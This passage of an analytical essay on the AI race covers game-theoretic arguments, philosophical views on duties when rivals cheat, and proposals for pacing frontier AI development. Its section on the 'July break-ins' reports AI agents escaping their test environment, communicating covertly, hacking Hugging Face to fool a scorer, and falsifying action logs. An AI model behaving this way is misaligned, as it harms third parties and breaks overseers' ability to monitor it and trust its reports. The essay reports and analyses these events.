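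A state has to avoid all three dangers to benefit from winning. If it had an 80% chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all of them would be only 51%. (These figures are invented.)

These dangers are why Katzke and Futerman treat the race as an assurance game, in which states need only moderate confidence that others will hold back in order to do so themselves. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. This is the only reading of their table for those two payoffs that fits their definition of the game. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 50%. States need less trust in each other the worse they expect a race to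 be, so inspections could be useful even if they missed some cheating.

Whether this argument favors holding back depends on what the rival is likely to do. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, a state concerned only with its own survival would build it.

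*The Manhattan Trap* is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who said that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. It is weaker against someone who wants a general technological or commercial lead, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a separate aim. People who expect AI to improve gradually can also reject the argument, but they then lose the main reason to think a lead of a few months would be decisive.

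### What racers may be getting wrong

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also argue that racing is against a country's own interests. They claim that racers underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain, and neglect the alternatives.

They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as roughly 100 million deaths or something equally bad:

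- An AI system with the wrong goals takes power.
- People use an obedient system to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting the technology.
- A series of smaller disruptions weakens society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand so much power to AI systems that they can't take it back.

Only the first of these five risks is a failure of alignment, so a developer that promises to solve alignment has not promised to prevent the other four. If each risk had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Perfect alignment would reduce that only to about 19% if it had no effect on the other risks, though in practice aligned AI might help with those too.

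Treaties and laws are among the remedies for the other dangers, and better AI can speed these up only so much, because people have to negotiate a treaty and decide whether to accept it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are particularly worried about nuclear weapons. AI might help one country locate another's missiles and submarines, and faster military decisions would leave less time to discover a false alarm. Racing governments would also have less time to agree on precautions and more reason to keep secrets.

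Supporters of racing reasonably reply that slower AI progress could also slow alignment research, since researchers may need more capable models to study, and such models may themselves do useful safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. They also point out that much safety research consists of testing for danger, which does little good if competition prevents the developer from stopping when the result is bad.

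The gain from winning may be smaller than racers expect because a lead of one generation might not bring military dominance. The leader might need to be 15 generations ahead, while its rivals steal or copy its models and consider sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reached only level two or three. A company needs level five to keep out the best-equipped state hackers.

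Their payoffs show why they need this point about gains as well as the one about risks. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. To reflect the neglected risks, they cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. But racing still gives a country the higher payoff whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). The game would become an assurance game only if racing alone were worth less than 3.

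They favour cooperation and carefully designed deterrence instead, which could make the rival less likely to race. They are unsure whether a country should race if it is certain its rival will, but they consider such certainty implausible. Racing would itself make the rival more likely to race.

### Provoking a rival that may not be racing

The triple risk in the October 2026 paper is losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. Two of its three authors wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers are not independent support for the same conclusion. The newer paper adds a different view of China, more doubt about war and a proposal that doesn't depend on trust.

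Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and they say mostly American sources have promoted the idea of a race. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has loosened controls on chip exports to China. If Washington now declares a race and acts accordingly, it may turn China into the determined rival it fears.

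Someone who distrusts Beijing should give little weight to its public statements of restraint, since it would say the same things if it were running a secret project. Chinese companies have also worked hard to keep up with American ones, but that shows only that they want to compete, not that the Chinese state has made superintelligence its top priority. China's intentions therefore remain uncertain, which is still a problem for an argument that assumes China is racing to build superintelligence.

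Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to an attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close, and attacking a nuclear power over its data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. Still, the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

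They propose sharing safety research even without an agreement. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each benefits if the other uses better safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing could work between countries that expect each other to cheat, because the recipient would use the methods to protect itself. Sharing is less safe when the research also makes AI more capable. For instance, a method that makes AI agents follow instructions reliably would also make them more useful to an army.

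### The July break-ins

The evidence that haste does harm comes from incidents and from people who have worked at AI companies, because nobody can test how the past few years would have gone if the companies had moved more slowly. The best-documented incident happened in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environment.

OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and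 datasets.

Many of the agents had received impossible tasks. Within hours of making contact, they found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. Some also falsified records of their actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

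OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. According to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

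If a regulator had asked OpenAI on 14 July whether its agents were under control, an honest employee might well have said yes. Outside checks are therefore useful even when a developer is honest. In this case, the victim discovered the break-in before the company that had caused it did.

The investigation also shows how slowly outsiders learn what happened. The investigators published their findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the week they mainly studied. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, although with safeguards that the test version lacked.

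But the incident does not prove that haste was the cause. Forlini describes inadequate monitoring, missed early signals and agents with a lot of time to spend on impossible tasks. A company in no hurry could have made the same mistakes. To show that competition was responsible, investigators would need evidence that managers had rejected better monitoring to save time, or a comparison with similar companies under less pressure.

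The investigation was limited too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and their assignment did not cover the company's own inquiry or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. But they took no payment, and they stated that they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

One incident cannot show how common a failure is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and fears that it could be the last one. This is a personal judgement about the future that the July records cannot confirm.

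### A resignation at Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

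Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. He also criticised OpenAI, in which he still owns shares. He therefore seems to have spoken against his financial interests, which makes his sincerity more credible but doesn't make his predictions more accurate.

His account to Mills was narrower than his public warning. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. This is direct testimony, though only one person's impression, that a company with a careful reputation can use distrust of its rivals as a reason to move fast.

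Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) reports warnings from several current and former employees. Outside the company, AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Security experts told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents already on record warranted tighter oversight, not panic.

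Insiders' testimony is most useful on matters they can observe. Hubinger is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and his answer was awkward for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. He cannot observe the chance of human extinction in the same way. Several employees who agree also should not be counted as independent sources, because they work together, read the same research and may have joined Anthropic because they already feared AI.

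Sceptics who want outside confirmation of developers' reassurances should, to be consistent, want it for their warnings too. A leading company might exaggerate the danger to win rules that keep out smaller competitors, as David Sacks suspects Anthropic of doing. Coxon's resignation is harder to explain that way, since he left the industry.

### Objections to limits on everyone

A limit restrains only the developers that obey it, so a reckless developer may gain an advantage. This objection is serious against voluntary limits but weaker against a law enforced by inspectors. A limit may also reduce the danger even if one developer ignores it.

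Suppose five developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 18%. If four of them obey a limit that cuts their risk to 1% each and the fifth carries on as before, the total falls to about 8%. The fifth developer's own risk would have to rise from 4% to more than about 15% for the limit to increase the total risk. That could happen if it took the lead and built much more powerful systems than it otherwise would have. The objection therefore depends on how reckless the fifth developer is and how close it is to the lead.

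A large project is also harder to hide than many other kinds of cheating because of the size of its data centres, but inspectors could still miss an unapproved experiment in a known data centre.

The government that imposes the limits may also act in bad faith. It could enforce them against companies it dislikes, spare its friends, or halt private research while its military continues its own. Anyone who distrusts companies because power and profit distort their judgement has to take this possibility seriously. Katzke and Futerman's warning about democracy applies here, and Rendall and colleagues fear that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States.

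This is a good argument against giving one agency secret and unlimited power over AI, but it doesn't justify leaving that power with a handful of companies, whose executives face fewer checks than most democratic governments. Legislators could publish the rules, let companies challenge decisions in court, and apply the same limits to military projects. These measures would not stop a government that ignored its own courts. But such a government could also seize an AI company, and it would gain a more powerful system if development had gone at full speed.

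Loss of control may also be unlikely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not establish the whole path. After an escape like the one in July, four more things would have to happen: the agents do serious damage, the damage spreads, people fail to stop it, and the survivors cannot recover. If each had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, an escape would have about a 6% chance of leading to permanent catastrophe. At 80% each, the chance would be about 41%. Nobody has measured these chances, and the July incident provides little evidence about the later steps.

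If the risk of losing control of AI is tiny, the case for slowing down to avoid it is weak, and supporters of a slowdown should admit this. Other dangers, including misuse and war, would remain. Developers have the best evidence about the size of the risk but also a strong interest in concluding that it is small, so outside checks are worth having even for someone who expects examiners to find few problems. If examiners kept finding that developers had their systems under control, that would be a good reason to relax limits on development.

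The last objection is that slower progress now could mean a sudden jump later. Suppose a treaty stops companies from training stronger models for 18 months, but chip factories keep running and the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every six months. When the pause ends, a company could train a model with eight times as much computing power as before. Without the pause, it would have built models at two and four times the original level first, and people could have learned from those models' failures. Researchers call the unused capacity a computing overhang.

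The jump is likely only if the limit ends all at once. Governments could instead double the maximum size of a training run every six months after the pause, so that developers reached each level 18 months later without skipping any. They could also limit the stock of chips, although companies need many of the same chips to serve customers with existing models. But a developer that expected its rivals to jump as soon as the pause ended would be tempted to jump too. If governments can't enforce a gradual restart, the overhang is a strong reason to avoid a long pause.

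Even if a pause limits computing power, researchers could also keep finding ways to train better models with the same chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. A limit on large data centres can therefore delay superintelligence but probably can't prevent it, and the value of the limit depends on how much safety research people complete in the meantime.

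## Whether other people's cheating cancels one's own duties

Even if a developer has good reason to think that its rivals will cheat and that it will lose ground unless it cheats too, cheating may still be wrong. That depends on what the developer owes and to whom. Philosophers were working on this question long before anyone built AI.

### Hobbes on going first

The classic defence of refusing to be the first to hold back comes from Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651). He imagines people living without government. Even those who would be content with what they have cannot trust their neighbours, so their most reasonable protection is "anticipation", overpowering others before others overpower them.

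Hobbes thinks people have duties even here. They must seek peace as far as they have any hope of getting it, and be willing to give up their freedom to do as they like if others will too. If the others refuse, nobody has to go first, because anyone who did would "expose himself to prey". Hobbes says the laws of nature always bind in conscience but not always in action. A person must always want everyone to follow these laws, but someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would bring about "his own certain ruin".

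Hobbes attaches conditions that keep this from being a general permission to race. Fear of cheating cancels an agreement only if the fear rests on something that happened after the parties agreed, such as a new sign that the other side will not perform. A bad reputation that did not stop someone from signing does not excuse them from performing. Anthropic cited the prospect of careless rivals when it dropped its pause pledge. By Hobbes's rule, that prospect would not release a party to a mutual agreement who had foreseen it. A party also cannot back out after the other side has done its part, so if developer A has waited its 90 days, developer B must wait too.

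For Hobbes, the duty to want peace also requires "an unfeigned and constant endeavour", so a developer that races only because it cannot trust its rivals still has to work for an arrangement that would let them all slow down. If it lobbies against every such arrangement, it breaches this duty even if it is right to distrust its rivals.

Hobbes's permission fits states better than companies. He says that kings have no power above them and face each other like gladiators with their weapons pointing, and Washington and Beijing are in much the same position. Two American companies live under a government that could bind them both, and Hobbes says the fear of going first is no longer reasonable where such a power compels people to keep their agreements. An American developer can fairly reply that no law yet makes its rivals wait. But Hobbes was also thinking of people who might be killed or enslaved,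 and a company that loses six weeks of sales is not in that kind of danger.

Hobbes says that nothing can be unjust where there is no common power. On this view, a state racing to develop AI would do no injustice to the bystanders it endangered. But its rivals would do no injustice by cheating either, so anyone who relies on this part of his theory gives up the right to complain of their bad faith.

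### Sharing a burden and endangering bystanders

A more demanding view starts from fairness. Hart (1955), in *Are there any natural rights?*, argued that when people limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint project, those who have obeyed the rules have a right to the same obedience from others who benefit. Philosophers call this the principle of fair play. According to Pomona College's lecture notes *Hart on Natural Rights*, Hart's reason is that mutual restriction makes everyone's freedom equal again. If A waits and B does not, B is freer than A and benefits from A's restraint.

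The right belongs to those who have kept the rules, so B loses its claim on A when it cheats. But if C, D and E are still waiting, A owes it to them to wait too, at least while enough of them remain for waiting to do any good.

The principle of fair play is hard to apply to developers that never joined a scheme of mutual restraint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes an objection by Robert Nozick. Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each of the 365 people in the neighbourhood a day to run it, playing records and telling amusing stories. Nozick thought you would not have to give up your day when it came, even if you had enjoyed listening, because people can't put you in their debt by giving you benefits you never asked for. A developer that profits from its rivals' caution could likewise argue that it never asked for this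 benefit and so owes them nothing in return.

A could not say this about its duty to avoid harming people, because that duty does not depend on joining anything. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes the principle of fairness from what he calls natural duties, which include the duty not to harm or injure others. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Natural duties*, explain that these duties bind people without any earlier voluntary act. A owes the duty not to harm to everyone it might hurt, including a nurse who has never heard of A or B. B's cheating can cancel something A owed to B, but not what A owes to the nurse, who has not cheated anybody.

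Suppose five developers agree to put $20 million a year each into a fund for safety research that all of them can use. Three stop paying but keep using the results, and then a fourth, Company A, stops too. The fifth company, which still pays, has grounds to complain about A, but the three free-riders do not. A should at least warn the fifth company, or offer to continue with a smaller fund whose results only the two of them can use. The public loses some useful research, but A has not endangered anyone by leaving unless its own models are unsafe without that research, in which case A has to do the work itself.

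Now suppose A has a model that can help people make biological weapons. Two rivals have already released models like it, so A releases its own without adding safeguards. The people who might die in an attack had no part in any bargain between developers. Even if A's release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people only from 2% to 2.2%, it adds 200 expected deaths a year. A is responsible for that increase even though its rivals are responsible for more of the risk.

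Many precautions both help a developer find faults in its own model and slow the race. Perhaps A needs 40 days of testing to find its model's faults, and agreed to wait another 50 only to slow the race. If everyone else cheats, A may drop the 50 days but not the 40. A will then be tempted to decide that 20 days of testing are enough. Hobbes's rule that nobody is a fit judge in his own cause is a reason to let someone else decide how much testing A needs.

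The duty to avoid endangering people is not absolute, since people are allowed to drive even though driving puts others at some risk. Rivals' actions can also affect what protects bystanders. If developer B is about to release a dangerous hacking tool, developer A might protect the public by rushing out a barely tested defence. A would then be claiming to fulfil its duty to bystanders, not to be free of it, and would have to show that rushing does protect them.

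### How much to give when others give less

The research still needs doing after the three companies leave the shared fund. If it is worth $100 million a year, must the two remaining companies pay $50 million each?

Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, would say no. Murphy argues that beneficence, the duty to do good for others, should not become more demanding as fewer people comply with it. Each person should do as much good as possible, but need not sacrifice more than they would have to if everyone did their part. On this view A owes $20 million but should spend it wherever the money now does the most good, which may differ from the original plan.

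A short reply to Murphy, *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), argues that although it may be unfair that we have to pay more because others have failed in their duty, the people who need help should not have to suffer for that failure either. Their suffering is also much worse than ours would be. The reply is strongest when the extra cost is small compared with what people would otherwise lose, as it probably is for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Its practical weakness is that if A always makes up the shortfall, the other companies have even less reason to pay. But that is an argument for making them pay, and until somebody does, the research still needs funding.

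This dispute is part of a wider literature on what morality requires when people often ignore it, which Kugelberg and Stemplowska survey in *Partial Compliance Theory*. Murphy's limit doesn't cover most of a developer's safety work, because the limit applies to doing good and most of that work prevents harm that the developer's own products would cause. Similarly, a chemical company that treats its waste is preventing harm to the people downstream, not giving them charity. Murphy's limit could cap what A gives towards research on other companies' models, but not what A spends on making its own models safe.

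### "If I don't, someone else will"

A developer might accept all this and still argue that its choice makes no difference to bystanders, because somebody else would build the same system. Opponents of abolition in Britain used the same excuse when they said that other nations would take over the slave trade if British ships gave it up. William Pitt, the prime minister, first disputed this prediction, saying that France was busy with a rebellion in its main colony and other countries lacked the capital. He then asked how anyone could ever end such an evil if every nation waited for the others.

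Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (the Polish translation of a paper he published in English in 1975), examines the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons, wishing that nobody did this work but knowing that another applicant would take the job. Glover points out that the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer or a guard at Bergen-Belsen, since someone can always be found for such jobs. Yet he considers the excuse hard to refute, especially for people who, like him, judge actions by their consequences.

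Glover distinguishes making no difference from making a small one. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, although the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that if 100 such acts together do noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a hundredth of it.

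Voting is different, because one more vote for a candidate who has already won by thousands doesn't change who wins. Some releases may likewise add nothing, because earlier models already gave attackers everything they could use. But pressure to hurry works more like the beans. Each developer that shortens its testing may speed up the others too little to measure, yet together they can still remove most of the time examiners have.

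Glover also looks for effects that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who turns the job down can do more useful work elsewhere and campaign against chemical weapons without seeming hypocritical. A scientist who takes it and secretly works slowly may become more deceitful in the rest of life. Refusals can also set off what Glover calls spirals, in which one person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same way, as in a run on a currency. These effects often defeat the excuse, but he admits that they don't always. An obscure scientist with a large family to feed and no other prospects might have no influence on anyone.

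In such a case, Glover thinks, refusing merely to keep one's hands clean gives too much weight to one's own purity when other people suffer as a result. He discusses Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot 20 captives. They offer to free 19 if the traveller shoots one. Williams does not say that the traveller should refuse, but he denies that accepting is obviously right, because people's moral feelings are part of who they are. Glover replies that we can admire the character of someone who cannot bring himself to shoot and still think he chose wrongly.

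Glover's critics think he focuses too narrowly on results. He argues that someone who leaves others to push a car uphill acts unfairly because the others have to push harder, while someone who doesn't vote makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) objects that a person who cares about fairness thinks unfairness is bad whether or not it adds to anyone's burden. If that is right, a developer that secretly breaks an agreement to wait wrongs the developers that keep it, even if they never lose a customer.

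Carolina Sartorio argues that people can be responsible for things they did not cause. In one of her cases, two workers can prevent an explosion only if both press a button, and each keeps reading a magazine instead. Each can truthfully say that pressing one button would have achieved nothing, yet neither seems innocent. Two developers that both race are in much the same position if both had to slow down for it to work.

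### What a developer that joins the race would have to show

Some developers say they joined the race to make it safer. When they say "someone else will," they may mean that the outcome would have been the same without them, that it would have been worse, or that they are not to blame for it. People switch between these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

To show that the outcome would have been the same, a developer needs evidence that a rival would have built an equally dangerous system at about the same time. Even a 93-day delay would change the outcome if people would have used that time to find the system's faults. The developer also has to show that the rival was not relying on its work, since a rival that copied it would have been slower without it. This argument is hard for a frontier company to make publicly if it also tells investors that nobody can match its models.

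The claim that things would have been worse needs more support. Glover's scientist fills a vacancy, so taking the job keeps someone else out of it. But a company that enters a race usually adds a competitor without removing one. Suppose four developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 15%. Then a more careful fifth developer joins, with a 1% chance. If the others carry on as before, the total rises to about 16%. If they copy its safeguards and their risk falls to 3% each, the total drops to about 12%. If they hurry to keep up with it and their risk rises to 5% each, the total rises to about 19%.

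These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the newcomer's own safety record matters less than its effect on the other companies. Good evidence that it helped would be rivals adopting a burdensome safeguard because the newcomer had done so (the hope behind a "race to the top"), or chips and researchers that it kept away from more careless companies. Outsiders would have to weigh this against every launch that rivals brought forward in response to the newcomer. The newcomer can't observe most of these effects itself, and it has a strong incentive to overestimate the good it does.

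Blame depends on what the developer knew and how it acted. Two gunmen who shoot the same victim at the same moment are both murderers, although the victim would have died even if only one had fired. So a company could be to blame for a reckless release even if it proved that the release changed nothing. Conversely, a company that joined the race after a careful and honest assessment might make things worse without deserving much blame.

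The relevant evidence is therefore about the decision itself, such as records of the alternatives the company considered and the risks its staff reported. It also helps to know whether the company wrote down in advance what would make it leave the race, for example a finding that its rivals had become as careful as it was. If a company says it is racing only to keep worse developers from winning, but would carry on after such a finding, it has some other reason for racing.

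## Slowing down without stopping: proposals and objections

Developers can slow down in many ways without stopping, and some need more trust than others. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts them into three kinds. Input limits cut the resources that go into AI development, mainly computing power. Safety gates hold a company back until it meets a safety standard. Speed limits cap the amount of progress in a given time.

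A company acting in bad faith could cheat on an input limit by labelling capability experiments as safety research, on a safety gate by hiding a bad test result, and on a speed limit by understating how capable its newest model is. Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but he warns that companies could game them fairly easily.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes an input limit that does not rely on companies to label their work honestly. It was written for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. In its example, each company must use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. The company must publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so auditors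 don't have to judge whether an experiment is really about safety. A company that used that share to improve capabilities would be giving its discoveries to its rivals.

They also suggest that companies could wait at least nine months after a model's training ends before using it for AI research. Ideally, they would limit the risk itself, for example by keeping the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. That limit would still allow a company to run a risk of about 11% over a year, and they concede that assessing such risks is subjective.

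### Amodei's three steps

The best-known plan comes from the head of a company that would have to obey it. In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside examiners with lasting, employee-like access, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' support.
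3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic adopted it on its own, and Amodei asked governments to impose it on the other companies. The second step requires American rivals to keep an agreement once evaluators can check their compliance. The third has to work between governments that expect each other to cheat.

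Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

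An older version of this argument appears in AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, which lists, as a common objection to a slowdown, the idea that safety work is best done just before someone builds the risky system. By itself, that idea would always be a reason to wait a little longer, since researchers will learn more from next year's models than from this year's. Amodei therefore needs a reason to act now, and he gives two: AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the July break-ins showed what a misaligned swarm of agents might do.

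His case against the 2023 pause is also narrower than it sounds. He counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing today, but legislators could have used extra time in 2023 too, since they did not need a deceptive model to draft an inspection law.

### The November proposal

In his second essay Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation, which according to Parekh would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

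1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators become compulsory.
4. A waiting period limits how fast AI can improve itself.
5. The government blocks models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

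In Leicht's terms, the second and fifth principles are safety gates and the fourth is a speed limit. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. Companies would also stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new rules.

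The most unusual part is a waiting period. After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to draw the line somewhere between the mundane ways companies already use AI in their research and a future in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

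A company could exploit several vague points in such a rule. Somebody has to decide when training ends and the wait begins, because developers often keep training a model after it is already useful. A company might also split one large improvement into several small ones and call none of them significant. Since all of this happens inside the company, the rule would depend on evaluators who can see which models its researchers are using.

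### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic itself has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that this is well short of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends and attributes the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei said the company might lengthen its wait.

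The company also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is separate from its pause in releasing new frontier models, which has no fixed length. Amodei said he wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that over 100 more were moving.

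OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had hoped for steps like these. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as expecting voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established".

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asks whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that someone inside the company would expose such a trick. That is plausible, since many employees would have to know, but relying on insiders is a much weaker safeguard than having an evaluator who can read the computing schedule.

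Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading has many causes, but the rise does not support the claim that shareholders will reject any delay.

### How much time the waits buy

The strongest criticism of the waiting periods is that they are too short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate the effects of the waiting periods with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of an input limit.

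| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
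| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year until an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

The waits have a modest effect because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model would make research 20% faster than its predecessor did, the company loses only 12 days of work at the old pace during a 60-day wait. The losses add up over successive models, but none of the waits comes near the year or two that Amodei says he wants. Delaying pretraining slows the company even less if its other research carries on, though Lifland thinks the modeled slowdown is slightly too small.

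These estimates are not independent. Lifland, Larsen and Dean belong to the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used its model. Lifland stresses that his figures are the middle of wide ranges. He also generously assumes that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar verdict with a simpler calculation. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control and that all progress stops for 14 days at each generation. This would delay the loss of control by 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50, and he now thinks 85 would have been more accurate.

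But a wait can do more than delay superintelligence. It also gives examiners time to inspect each model before it helps build the next one. If a hidden flaw takes 60 days to find, a 60-day wait is just long enough, but a 14-day wait is too short. Anthropic's researchers can also use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, which may give safety a head start. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a test on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, with five to seven days each. A result on one problem is weak evidence about the rest of the field, and the head start disappears if researchers pass off capability work as safety work.

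Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and values it partly as practice. A company that has never kept a model away from its own researchers will find out during those two weeks which of its systems depend on the model.

### Is the race to the top still a race?

Amodei defends Anthropic's presence at the frontier with what he calls a race to the top, in which a company shows by example that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes others to match them. He denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI" before anyone else can build an unsafe version.

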